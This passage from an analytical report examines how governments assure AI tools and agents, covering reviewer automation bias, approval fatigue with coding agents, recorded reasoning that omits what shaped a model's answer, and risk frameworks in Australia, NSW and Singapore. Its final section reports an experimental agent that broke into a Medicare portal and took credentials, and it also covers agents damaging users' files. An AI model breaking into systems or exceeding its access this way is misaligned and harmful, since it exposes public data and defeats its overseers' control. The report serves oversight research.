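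Reviewers also bring their own preferences. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) reports an experiment in which personnel and banking staff in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. They were just as likely to follow an AI that discriminated as one designed to be fair. An agency that relies on its clerks to catch unfair outcomes would need another check, such as comparing results across groups.

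Good reviews from staff don't show that a tool has improved decisions. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, ran a randomised trial with officials who decide unemployment claims in Colorado. A language model drafted follow-up questions to claimants and employers, which the officials could edit. The officials rated the system highly, and the questions were much better than those in past cases. Yet officials in the trial who worked without the AI did just as well and took no longer. The AI may have made work more consistent across officials, which would be of some value to claimants. Without the control group, the agency would have credited the AI with an improvement that had another cause.

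### How people supervise agents

The best data on supervising agents come from programmers, who were among the first to use agents widely. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

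Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are probably harmless, and a careful reviewer would approve those too, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. To test whether people catch dangerous requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and replaced one request in each session with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

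An automated check, the "auto mode" of the title, blocked 937 of the same commands, including 800 that the testers approved. By these figures, it missed 116 commands, six of which the testers refused. Adding human review to the automated check would have raised the share of commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose by approving a bad command. A clerk who knows the claimant's file might be more careful. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that constant approval requests don't work but points out that the automated check still misses 11%. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, but it made the automated check the default on several plans in August 2026. An agency that relies on human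 approval should find out whether the product it bought still prompts for it.

Experienced users supervise AI agents differently from beginners. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions (in the loop) to actively monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed (on the loop). That is plausible, but people often interrupted because the agent lacked context or was too slow, and the figures don't show how many harmful actions they stopped in time.

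Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that developers struggle to review code written by agents and sometimes treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code is correct. Developers can at least run those tests within minutes and restore the old code if something breaks. A benefits clerk has no comparable test to check whether version C interpreted a letter about a divorce correctly.

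When programmers' review of agents fails, it is often because they have stopped reviewing. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of damage that agents did to people's files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, including some of the same reports, the approval request showed a command without making its effect clear. People report agents that go wrong far more readily than agents that work properly, so these numbers don't measure how common such damage is.

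### One owner and five agents

The New South Wales government's *AI agent usage and deployment guidance* (Digital NSW, 2025) sets a default limit of three to five agents per owner, the person who looks after them, with exemptions on approval. The guidance isn't mandatory. It makes approval checkpoints optional for autonomous agents and has the owner monitor for anomalies.

Suppose the owner checks every action taken by five copies of version C. If each copy takes 200 actions a day and each check takes 30 seconds, the 1,000 checks would take 8 hours and 20 minutes, without a break or any other work. Checking three copies would take five hours. Thirty seconds is also optimistic, because the caseworkers studied by Gosciak and colleagues typically took 37 seconds to answer a multiple-choice question with no file to open. At that pace, checking five copies would take more than ten hours.

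The limit is on the number of agents, but a reviewer's workload depends on the number of actions. Five agents that each take 20 actions a day need only 50 minutes of checking in total, whereas one agent that takes 2,000 needs almost 17 hours. A limit on actions per reviewer would make more sense. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting one for each level of risk and, when the load exceeds it, slowing the system down, pausing less important agents or adding reviewers.

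Many agencies could pay people to check every action, so money is probably not the main obstacle. If all 40,000 claims a year take 12 actions each, checking every action at 30 seconds takes 4,000 hours, or about two and a half full-time jobs. It is much less certain that anyone could stay attentive while doing this. By the 50th check, Anthropic's testers were missing about 95% of the dangerous commands, and at 30 seconds each, a reviewer would reach that point in 25 minutes.

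The agency could check fewer actions instead. The table assumes that ten of the 1,000 daily actions (1%) are wrong and that each claim takes 12 actions.

| What the clerk checks | Checks a day | Time per check | Total time | Wrong actions the clerk sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 1,000 | 30 seconds | 8 h 20 min | All 10 |
| A random 5% | 50 | 30 seconds | 25 min | One every two days, on average |
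| The final update of each claim | 83 | 5 minutes | 6 h 55 min | Those that leave a trace in the final record |
| Irreversible actions only, if they are 0.8% of the total | 8 | 10 minutes | 1 h 20 min | Those that are irreversible or feed visibly into one that is |

A reviewer can see a wrong action and still not stop it. If the clerks did no better than Anthropic's testers, they would stop one or two of the ten wrong actions even if they checked everything.

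Random sampling saves the most time but prevents very few errors. On a typical day there is a 60% chance that the sample contains none of the ten wrong actions, and any wrong actions outside the sample take effect. Over a month of 20 working days, the clerk checks 1,000 actions and can estimate the error rate to within about 0.6 percentage points, if the clerk recognises the errors. This helps the clerk notice if the agent has got worse. As in testing, rare errors are mostly missed. An error that occurs once in 10,000 actions would turn up in the sample about once every 200 working days.

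Checking only irreversible actions would require far fewer checks if the 0.8% figure held for a benefits agent, but the agent's share would probably be far higher because its job is to send letters and change payments. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of actions by agents on its general service appear irreversible, such as emailing a customer. Claude made those classifications, and almost half of the activity was software engineering. If one action in every claim is hard to undo, the agency is back to 83 checks a day, which would take most of a working day at five minutes each.

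A checkpoint on the last step can also miss an error made earlier. If the agent misreads a date, for instance, the clerk still sees a tidy calculation and a plausible amount. The checkpoint will not catch an agent that skips difficult claims without flagging them either, because a skipped claim never produces an action to approve.

Human review also depends on sorting actions correctly. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which software blocks forbidden actions, allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person, based on whether each action is reversible and how much damage it could do. If the software misclassifies a dangerous action as low-risk, nobody reviews it. In the Canadian ticketing example, sending a reply would have looked harmless, although it also closed the case. The Government of Canada sets a stricter test in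 its guide, which calls for a review step for any action that changes a system's state, unless the impact is demonstrably low and the action is trivial to reverse.

### Explanations and recorded reasoning

A clerk who could see why version C stopped a payment might check it faster and better. The Australian addendum suggests recording the agent's chain of thought, the text in which a language model works through a problem before it answers. It also suggests prompting the model to "think step-by-step" so that the agency can capture this text.

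Explanations have a mixed record as an aid to oversight. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compared people who rated items unaided with people who had various kinds of AI help. When the AI was wrong, seeing its judgement with evidence and reasoning cut the odds of a correct rating by roughly half. Seeing only the judgement had a smaller effect, which could have been due to chance. People seem more likely to accept an AI's mistake when it comes with supporting arguments. Green cites earlier experiments in which explanations increased people's trust even when the explanations had no connection to how the algorithm worked.

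That is a particular concern with chain of thought, which is more text from the same model, not a readout of the calculation that produced the answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested the connection between the two by slipping hints about the answer into questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. Both models are now well out of date, and these percentages don't transfer to their successors, but they are a good reason not to assume that a recorded chain of thought is complete.

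The record still has some use. If version C refuses a claim and writes that the claimant's savings exceed the limit, a clerk can look up the savings and the limit. If both are right, the refusal is correct whatever led the model to it. The record is much weaker evidence that nothing improper influenced the decision, because an agent that treats people from one district more harshly could give a valid-sounding reason every time. To detect that, the agency could change only the address in a set of test claims and see whether the decisions change.

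A log of the tools the agent used and the values it passed to them is more dependable, if ordinary software writes it and the agent can't alter it. A clerk can tell from such a log that version C opened the wrong file, but not why it did.

### What could make review work better

Having people approve fewer, larger items is one of the better-supported ideas. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some rejections probably reflect taste rather than errors, but they show that people engage with plans. For version C, a clerk could approve "ask for the March payslip, then recalculate from 3 April" before the agent starts. The agency would also need software to stop the agent from departing from the plan.

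Technical limits can eliminate many requests for human approval. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites an Anthropic figure that letting Claude Code act freely inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, reduced these requests by 84%. That figure measures the drop in interruptions, and the change improves safety only if the sandbox is set up correctly.

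The way a system presents advice also matters. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants saw an AI's two most likely answers on questions where its confidence was low. Their accuracy rose from 44% to 61% when the AI was right and didn't change significantly when it was wrong. So bad advice doesn't always do the damage it did to the caseworkers in Los Angeles. A system can also withhold advice when its confidence is low. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that this reduced the harm from wrong advice in clinical cases, but clinicians missed more conditions that were present. Clerks might similarly take a lack of advice from version A to mean that a claim is complete.

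Another approach is to make reviewers think before they see the answer. Green cites evidence that people do better when they make a preliminary decision first. A clerk could write down the benefit rate and the deadline before opening version B's letter, which would take perhaps another minute. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested prompts of this general kind on people reviewing an AI's plans and drafts. Only some of the differences in how often people accepted faulty work were statistically significant, so the choice of prompt needs testing as well.

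Rotating reviewers is still mostly a recommendation. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes moving staff between tasks to prevent fatigue and keeping reviewers separate from people who benefit when the agent's work is approved. The decline among Anthropic's testers suggests that short shifts would help, but even fresh testers refused only about 17% of the dangerous commands, so rotation alone would leave most of the problem unsolved.

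Green reports that training reduces some aspects of automation bias but doesn't eliminate it, and in the experiment by Gosciak and colleagues, years of experience were only weakly related to accuracy. Regular practice may do more to maintain reviewers' skills than to make them more vigilant. The Government of Canada suggests that experts occasionally do an AI agent's tasks by hand and compare the results, which would also show whether staff can still do the work.

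Seeded errors are mistakes that an agency deliberately puts among real work to see whether reviewers catch them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends them as a test of oversight, and Anthropic's experiment was in effect a large test of this kind. The experiment shows that seeded errors can measure vigilance, but not that they improve it. An agency would have to ensure that a seeded payment change never takes effect, as Anthropic did by changing only the text that the testers saw. It would also need enough seeded errors to estimate the catch rate precisely. If clerks catch 10 out of 20, the true rate could plausibly be between about 30% and 70%, a range that narrows to between 40% and 60% if they catch 50 out of 100.

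An agency could run this test beforehand, with its own clerks working at their normal pace, and give the result to the officer who signs the approval. If version C would mishandle 400 claims a year and the clerks catch half of the seeded errors, the officer is accepting a residual risk of about 200 mishandled claims a year.

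## What pilots, interviews and audits of the frameworks found

Daniel Ward of the New South Wales Office for AI told Digital NSW that the state redesigned its AI assessment in 2026 because the 2022 questionnaire took upwards of 40 hours and needed a lot of specialist input, even for low-risk uses. The first stage of the new AI Assessment Framework has 16 questions and takes about 15 minutes. Staff describe features such as the system's autonomy, its data and the decisions it influences, and built-in scoring turns their answers into a risk rating, which staff previously assigned themselves. Higher-risk uses go on to a more detailed second stage.

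### How New South Wales scores risk now

CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, helped refine and test the scoring. CSIRO's *Building Trust in Government AI* explains that the method separates intrinsic risk from design risk. Intrinsic risk exists whether a person, ordinary software or AI does the job, while design risk comes from choices such as how much autonomy the system has and whether someone can correct its mistakes. Versions A and C, the classifier and the agent, would share some intrinsic risk because both deal with people's benefits, but version C would presumably score worse on autonomy. That improves on the 2022 form, whose row on sensitive data could put all three versions at the top of the scale.

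The scoring has four layers. One treats certain uses as high-risk by default, such as those involving health, safety or fundamental rights. Another flags dangerous combinations, such as sensitive data with no means of redress. A third is meant to catch high risks that those two miss. The last adds up a score and compares it with the earlier results, since a mismatch may point to an unusual case.

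CSIRO ran this logic on more than 2,400 use cases. Twenty were reference cases with known ratings, taken from real state projects, examples in the EU AI Act and recorded incidents. CSIRO reports that the logic consistently identified the high-risk cases, but it gives no error rates. Even if the logic rated all 20 reference cases correctly, its error rate on similar cases could be as high as about 14% at the usual 95% confidence level, and that calculation assumes a random sample, which these cases were not. The other cases help find odd combinations of answers but don't confirm that the ratings are correct. CSIRO acknowledges that the tests also showed where expert review is still necessary.

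NSW has made some of its risk ratings stricter. In 2022, a public-facing chatbot was an example of midrange risk. According to the NSW Government's *NSW strengthens AI oversight with modernised framework*, a public-facing chatbot that helps people apply for services now counts as high risk, because it could collect sensitive information and influence the advice people receive. The agency responsible for the chatbot must complete a privacy impact assessment and cyber security and legal reviews, meet accessibility requirements, and submit the chatbot to the state's AI Review Committee.

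The committee consists of independent experts and public servants. Its advice isn't binding, according to Digital NSW's *AI Review Committee*. Brookes, in *NSW govt to refresh AI framework*, reports that the committee passed 12 projects in its first year and that all of them needed changes first. These were high-value or high-risk projects, so they are weak evidence about ordinary ones.

A policy issued in mid-2026 added a step before the questionnaire. *NSW govt issues AI Operational Policy* (Gliddon, 2026) reports that agencies must register every AI use case but apply the framework only if registration shows that they need to. Registration should at least leave a record of the 200 chatbot subscriptions that the 2022 exemption for commercial products let through.

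### Twelve supplier updates a year

Suppose the provider of version B, the letter-drafting system, updates its model 12 times a year and the agency repeats its assessment each time. At 40 hours per assessment, the year's assessments would take 480 hours, or about 13 weeks of one person's working time. At 15 minutes each, they would take three hours. At the NSW Government's more cautious figure of "less than 30 minutes", they would take less than six hours.

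An agency would not spend 480 hours a year reassessing a tool that drafts letters. In practice, it would reassess the tool once a year or on no fixed schedule. This is why BCG credits the redesign with making reassessment more feasible.

The comparison somewhat overstates the new framework's advantage, because the 40 hours covered a whole assessment and the 15 minutes cover only the first stage. The new framework probably does save time for a low-risk tool. But Version C might well score high, and an update could then also reopen the privacy, security and legal reviews. If those reviews together took 30 hours each time, 12 updates would take 363 hours, and the saving would be small.

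It is also doubtful whether a supplier's update requires a reassessment. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) summarises a state circular of 30 July 2026 that requires agencies to reassess a use case whenever its risk, context or functionality changes. Apolitical's *New South Wales AI Assessment Framework* lists the triggers as changes to features, datasets, purpose or decision context. A new model that does the same job arguably changes none of these, as with Canada's trigger. iTnews understands that systems approved under the old framework don't need a fresh assessment either, unless their scope, risk or features have changed greatly (*NSW gov to make AI risk assessments less "subjective"*). So 12 updates could lead to no reassessments.

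If the agency did it anyway, staff would give nearly the same answers and get the same rating all 12 times, because Version B still drafts letters, uses the same records and has a clerk reading its output. The rating wouldn't change even if the April model had started leaving out the paragraph on appeal rights. The rating measures how much harm the job could do. An update mostly affects how well the system does the job, and the agency needs a new test to measure that.

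A fast score can also be wrong, because it depends on what staff know about their system. The Canadian agency whose agent was closing tickets would have honestly answered that the agent only drafted replies and routed cases. Built-in scoring makes the rating more consistent but can't correct a mistaken answer. Apolitical argues that agencies can no longer decide for themselves that nothing further is necessary, which is true as long as the answers are right. If a use wrongly scores low, staff may never get to the deeper questions, which Apolitical describes as optional but recommended.

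### The Australian Government's pilot

A federal pilot showed, among other things, how well staff recognise AI risks. Between September and November 2024, 21 agencies volunteered to try a draft of the Australian Government's AI assurance framework. The draft had 11 sections. Staff who rated every risk as low in the first three could stop there if an executive endorsed it. Everyone else was supposed to go on to the legal, technical and governance questions in the remaining sections.

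The Digital Transformation Agency's *Context, data and rationale* says the agencies reported 43 assessments. Twenty-two stopped after section 3, 14 went further, and the agencies didn't say whether the other seven stopped there or continued. Only two uses received a high rating. None of the 14 longer assessments was finished during the pilot, and none got through legal review.

Fifteen of the 23 survey respondents said the process had identified risks that existing processes would have missed. About four in ten said it had led to changes in the project, which is stronger evidence that the process was useful, because a respondent can praise a form that made no difference. But five of the 21 agencies returned no survey, and with 23 responses the margin of error on the first result is around 20 percentage points. The pilot studied the process of filling in the form but not the content of the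 assessments, so it provides no evidence that the risk ratings were correct.

Rating the risk was the hardest part. In the Digital Transformation Agency's *Findings and recommendations*, 43% of survey responses named it as particularly challenging. The draft told staff to rate each risk after taking safeguards into account, so they had to judge the danger and how well the safeguards worked at the same time. For example, a team could rate version C as low-risk because a clerk approves its updates, without writing down how serious a wrong update would be or how often the clerk would miss one. Participants also observed that officers "don't know what they don't know" about the ways AI could cause harm.

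The Digital Transformation Agency suggests that there were few high-risk uses because the pilot was short and voluntary and agencies were cautious about AI. It says staff may also have mistaken riskier uses for low-risk ones and so stopped at section 3. That would be a serious weakness in any framework where the first rating determines how much scrutiny follows, including the new one in New South Wales.

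Legal review failed for more practical reasons. Lawyers wanted to know exactly which aspects they were signing off, and they usually needed several weeks, but the pilot lasted only three months. Some would have had to buy outside advice.

The pilot never tested reassessment, which is its most important gap for generative AI. The draft required agencies to reassess a system after a major change in its scope, usage or operation, but no system in the pilot underwent such a change. The agencies therefore tested the part of the framework that works best for static systems, mostly on simple uses still at an exploratory stage.

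The Digital Transformation Agency acted on the main criticisms. In the updated tool, staff first rate the inherent risk, before considering any safeguards. Under the agency's guidance, they explain near the end how safeguards have changed the residual risk. If the inherent risk is high, the agency using the tool must take extra steps under the federal AI policy, whatever the safeguards. This would stop version C from being rated low-risk merely because a clerk is in the loop.

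The Digital Transformation Agency also renamed the "assurance framework" the "AI impact assessment tool", because it saw the document as a form that supports an agency's other processes and was never meant to be a complete assurance mechanism by itself. The change is sensible because a completed form records what a team believes about its system, and an officer who signs off based on the form still needs the test results.

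The Digital Transformation Agency found no strong case for a central body to oversee high-risk uses, though it left room to revisit the question if numbers grew. The pilot's evidence seems too thin to support that finding, because it included only two high-risk assessments, both unfinished, and they are not evidence against such a body. The experience of the New South Wales committee, where all dozen projects needed changes, suggests that one is needed.

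### Singapore's pilot of outside testing

Singapore took a different approach and tested working applications. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority, launched its pilot in February 2025. It matched 17 organisations that had built or deployed generative applications with 16 specialist testing firms. According to the foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), the testers had to come from outside the organisation and test the whole application, including its data and connections, rather than only the underlying model.

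Nine of the applications were in full production, seven in beta or limited release, and one still in testing. Most were for staff, such as a system that summarised medical reports at Changi General Hospital, and five served customers or citizens. Twelve had a human in the loop. Most of the organisations were companies, including banks and software firms, so the pilot shows more about what testing involves for a motivated business than for a benefits agency.

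The testers spent much of their time deciding what to test, because they first had to establish what a good answer looked like. At the hospital, a general quality score might weight all facts in a summary equally, but a summary that gets the number of polyps wrong is useless however well it covers everything else.

The testing firm Softserve dealt with this at the hospital by also checking the steps before the final answer. It compared the facts the model had extracted from the reports with a correct list. It then ran the extracted facts through the decision tree in the medical guidelines and compared the result with the model's recommendation. Both checks used ordinary software. An agency could do much the same with version C by checking the date and income it took from a claim, then using the benefit rules to calculate the payment independently.

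Thirteen of the 17 participants found it a major challenge to get suitable test data. Few had usable historical records, and standard benchmarks were no help with questions about an organisation's own documents. Most relied on realistic cases written for the application, often with a language model's help, and on simulations of unusual situations. Most also used another language model to grade the answers and had people check a sample of its grades. Some testers reported that the same input gave different outputs, which made their results hard to repeat.

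Most tests used a few hundred cases, which by the 3/n rule is enough to find common faults but not rare ones. Two firms used tens or even hundreds of thousands. In a guest article in the report, a co-founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI says that about 10,000 prompts are needed for 99.99% confidence of catching a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time. The correct figure is about 92,000, and 10,000 random prompts would have only a 63% chance of including such a failure. An agency that buys tests should have someone who can check this kind of arithmetic.

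Many of the tests took 50 to 100 hours of work, spread over two to four weeks, and a few took hundreds of hours. These figures are a more realistic basis for estimating the work of reassessment than the 15-minute questionnaire. If the agency repeated a 50- to 100-hour test after each of version B's 12 updates, it would spend 600 to 1,200 hours a year. Repeat tests should take much less time, because the agency would already have its cases and pass marks, but someone would still have to read the letters or check the model that grades them. Even if each repeat took a tenth of the work, the tests would take 60 to 120 hours a year, compared with three hours for the questionnaire.

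It would also need people to do the work. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts over 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, but says independent third-party firms are a relatively small part of it and face many barriers.

The AI Verify Foundation chose not to see the test results, probably because companies would otherwise have been reluctant to take part. The pilot therefore doesn't show how many of the 17 applications were good enough, or whether outside testers found faults that the organisations had missed. It also covered very little agentic AI, since only three applications used a language model to direct a series of steps. The report calls testing inside the application necessary for agents, but its example comes from outside the pilot. According to AI Verify Foundation's *What’s next?*, the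 draft starter kit that followed covers four risks: hallucination, undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to adversarial attack. If an agent wrongly changes a record without having been attacked, the error doesn't fit neatly under any of these.

### What officials and suppliers told BCG

BCG's 2026 study describes daily experience with the frameworks. One agency found 71 points at which different teams asked for the same or similar information about data, finance, ethics, project management and assurance. If each took 20 minutes, answering them all would take almost 24 hours. Another team had a prototype generative assistant that sorted enquiries and helped staff draft replies. It performed well, but the team then needed overlapping privacy, legal, procurement and executive approvals, and nobody could say what evidence was necessary or who made the final decision.

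Risk ratings also varied between processes. One use was medium-risk under a national threshold but high-risk under the agency's internal rules, which meant a much heavier review. Reviewers who were unsure what AI could do tended to rate generative uses as high-risk by default. A senior German official complained of "exquisitely governing very basic, low-risk AI use cases". Interviewees said some teams abandoned worthwhile projects because the process looked too hard, and several interviewees worried about staff turning to unapproved tools.

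Suppliers complained of being asked for information they didn't have. One agency asked a platform provider how a foundation model had been trained and for evidence that it complied with the law in a particular sector. The request was reasonable, but the provider couldn't answer it because another company had trained the model. BCG recommends asking the developer about the model, the platform provider about settings and change management, and the firm that installed the system about its connections, while the agency stays responsible for how it uses the result. This makes sense, but it only helps if the developer replies, and a benefits agency without a contract with the developer has little means of insisting.

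BCG is less convincing about a customer who wanted a guarantee that a platform's capabilities wouldn't change during the contract. It treats the request as a mismatch because continuous releases were fundamental to the service. It concedes that the concern was not unreasonable, but this understates the customer's case. An officer who approves a system based on a March test has good reason to want the tested version still running in June.

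The study drew on about 20 interviews across ten countries, or around two per country, with vendors as well as officials and regulators. BCG describes what they said as illustrative. The 71 points come from one agency, so the study doesn't show how many a typical agency has. BCG also has an interest in the conclusion because it advises governments on adopting AI. It funded and developed the study jointly with the software company Salesforce, which employs two of the five authors, one of whom leads a practice in agentic technology. Authors with these ties are likely to notice slow approvals sooner than systems that should have been stopped.

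They do make some points against that interest. BCG says some agents may be inappropriate for government even with better assurance, particularly where decisions affect people's rights, eligibility or access to services. It also argues that the layer around the model, including the model's instructions and permitted actions, often determines the risk more than the model does. Current frameworks, it says, don't adequately assign responsibility for that layer. In many of BCG's examples, a company like Salesforce would supply it.

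### What auditors found

Auditors can ask for records, so their findings are harder to dismiss than those from a survey or an interview. In a February 2025 report on AI governance at the Australian Taxation Office, the Australian National Audit Office found no clearly defined arrangements for assuring and approving AI models throughout their design, development and deployment. It also found no evidence that the tax office had regular, structured monitoring of the models it had built and put into production.

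The tax office built these models itself. An agency that builds a model decides when to change it and can look at its training data, so the usual difficulties of using a supplier's language model don't explain the lack of monitoring. An agency that doesn't monitor a model it built is unlikely to do better with version C, where it would also have to watch for changes made by a supplier.

In a similar case, the New South Wales auditor found that Revenue NSW, which collects fines and debts, had not revisited its risk assessments for garnishee order systems since 2023. These orders take money straight from a person's bank account. Revenue NSW had a strong reason to keep the assessments up to date. According to iTnews' *Revenue NSW directed to document its AI risk*, the NSW Ombudsman found in 2021 that the agency was unlawfully issuing the orders by machine without human oversight, and in some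 cases the system had emptied the accounts of vulnerable people living on welfare payments.

Two audits can't establish how common this is, and auditors tend to look where they expect problems. But both audits looked at the years after approval, which the Australian and Singaporean pilots were too short to cover. Both found a basic failure that a better questionnaire wouldn't have prevented, because staff weren't going back to the one they had.

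### Too much review and too little

Many of BCG's interviewees think low-risk tools get too much review. BCG also finds that the frameworks deal poorly with agents and with AI inside purchased platforms. Both complaints can be true, even within one agency, though they rest on different kinds of evidence.

Over-review is the better documented of the two, with the 40-hour form, the 71 duplicated questions and the abandoned projects. Most of this testimony comes from people who wanted to deploy something, and they may have underrated the risk. The federal pilot also partly contradicts it. In nearly 90% of its survey responses, participants reported that completing the document took no more than five working days, and teams with low-risk uses generally found the short version straightforward. The burden therefore seems to come more from the number of separate reviews that agencies add than from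 any single government-wide form.

The evidence of under-review is more indirect, since nobody has counted how many agents went into use without proper scrutiny. The pilots included hardly any agents. BCG reports that agencies struggle to assess general assistants inside office software because the frameworks are designed for narrowly defined uses. The audits show that monitoring lapsed even for simpler systems, and the federal pilot raises the possibility that staff unknowingly rate risky uses as low-risk.

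A likely explanation for both is that projects trigger reviews. A team that wants a tool to summarise meetings has to ask for permission, so it goes through privacy, legal, security and procurement reviews one after another. If a supplier adds an agent to software the agency already uses, there may be no project or application to review. The amount of scrutiny then depends on how the agency acquired the AI, when it should depend on what the AI can do.

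Faster triage could help with both problems if agencies used the time it saves for testing. Suppose an agency has 20 low-risk tools. Assessing them takes 800 hours at 40 hours each, but only five hours at 15 minutes each. The 795 hours saved would be enough for eight to 16 tests of the size common in Singapore, so the agency could test version C before approval and again after several updates. The hours aren't fully interchangeable, because project staff and lawyers who can't test an agent work many of them. An agency under pressure to cut costs may also keep the savings, and then the low-risk tools would get less review and version C would get no more than before.

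## Incidents involving generative AI and agents in government

In several well-known incidents, the amount of scrutiny also depended on how the AI reached the public body. A city ran its own chatbot, a police force used an ordinary office assistant, a department bought a report that consultants had partly written with AI, and an AI company's agent broke into a government portal. These cases are ordered by how much chance the public body had to assess the AI beforehand, from most to least. For each case, it helps to know what approval applied, which of the five assumptions failed, who found the problem and what changed afterwards.

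### A chatbot, an office assistant and a consultant's report

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot as a pilot in October 2023 to answer business owners' questions, and warned users that some answers might be wrong. In March 2024, reporters at The Markup, a news site that investigates technology, asked the chatbot about local law. According to its answers, employers could take a share of their workers' tips and landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers, both of which are illegal in New York.

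The assumption of bounded output failed, and nobody reviewed the chatbot's answers before they reached the public. The warning left the checking to users, but a shopkeeper who asks because they don't know the law is poorly placed to spot a wrong answer. The answers also varied, so a tester who asked only once might have passed the chatbot. The Markup got a correct answer about vouchers at least once, but ten of its staff who asked the same question all got the wrong one.

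The city strengthened the warnings and left the chatbot online. Almost two years later, in January 2026, the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, said he planned to shut it down. Canada's reassessment trigger would not have helped, because the chatbot's functionality and scope had not changed. Agencies also need a trigger for reassessing a system when the evidence about it changes, as it did here.

Assurance built for static systems assumes that each system has a defined purpose, and that assumption failed at West Midlands Police in England. In late 2025 the force supported a ban on fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv at a match in Birmingham. The intelligence it used to support the ban mentioned an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that had never taken place. The chief constable told MPs that the force didn't use AI, but wrote to them in January 2026 that the error had come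 from Microsoft's Copilot, and retired within days. Copilot was only part of the problem, because the police inspectorate found other inaccuracies in the force's case for the ban.

The force may have approved Copilot as office software, but it is very unlikely that anyone had assessed it as a source of evidence for restricting the public. The chief constable's first answer is at least as worrying as the invented match, because a named officer can't accept the risk of a use they don't know about.

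Deloitte's report for the Australian government was itself a piece of assurance. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid the firm about A$440,000 to review the rules and software it uses to penalise jobseekers who miss their obligations. After the department published the report in July 2025, Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed references to works that don't exist, including a book attributed to a real law professor. The Australian Financial Review reported the errors in August. A corrected version, released in October, removed the false references and an invented quotation from a court judgment, and disclosed that Deloitte had used a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee, and the department said the findings and recommendations still stood.

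As far as the public record shows, no AI approval applied to the report. The department had bought a document, and an agency buying a document normally assesses the contract and the firm, not the software the firm's staff use. The output was again unbounded, but checking it would have been simple. The original report listed about 140 references, and looking them all up at three minutes each would have taken about seven hours. Both Deloitte and the department had people who could have done that, but neither had a strong reason to, because a reader who doesn't know that a model helped write a report has no particular reason to suspect invented sources. A duty to disclose AI use in contracts would therefore have helped more here than another question on a form.

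### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, an experimental OpenAI agent got into a portal of statistics about Medicare, Australia's universal health scheme. Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, runs the portal. The agent was researching medical spending as part of internal training and evaluation, without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to the Medicare portal when that failed. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and messages tabled in parliament.

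The public learned of this more than three months later. The dates below are in Australian time (in the United States, the breach happened on 18 June).

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
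| 11 September | Agency staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the vulnerability, and the national cyber security centre receives a report | 88 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it | 97 |

OpenAI found the breach by reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. For the first 54 of the 83 days before the email, the company apparently didn't know what its agent had done. It then took 29 days to tell anyone in Australia. Fortune (2026) reports that the EU's AI Act gives providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks 15 days to report a serious incident, and two days for the most severe. A similar 15-day rule in Australia, counted from 12 August, would have brought the email forward by two weeks but would not have shortened the 54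 days before that.

The government also lost time. OpenAI had written to a mailbox for tip-offs from the public, and staff found the message almost 36 hours later during a daily check. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that Albanese criticised both the delay and the choice of mailbox.

OpenAI's account of what the agent reached changed within three weeks. In the email of 10 September, its security team wrote that it had found no evidence of access to patient records, personal information or credentials. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), dated 28 September, the company apologised for the unauthorised access and for its response. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026), it now acknowledged that the agent had retrieved credentials, internal files and aggregate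 statistics, and had written files to the system. It still had no evidence that the agent had reached medical records. The information taken has since become public, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026).

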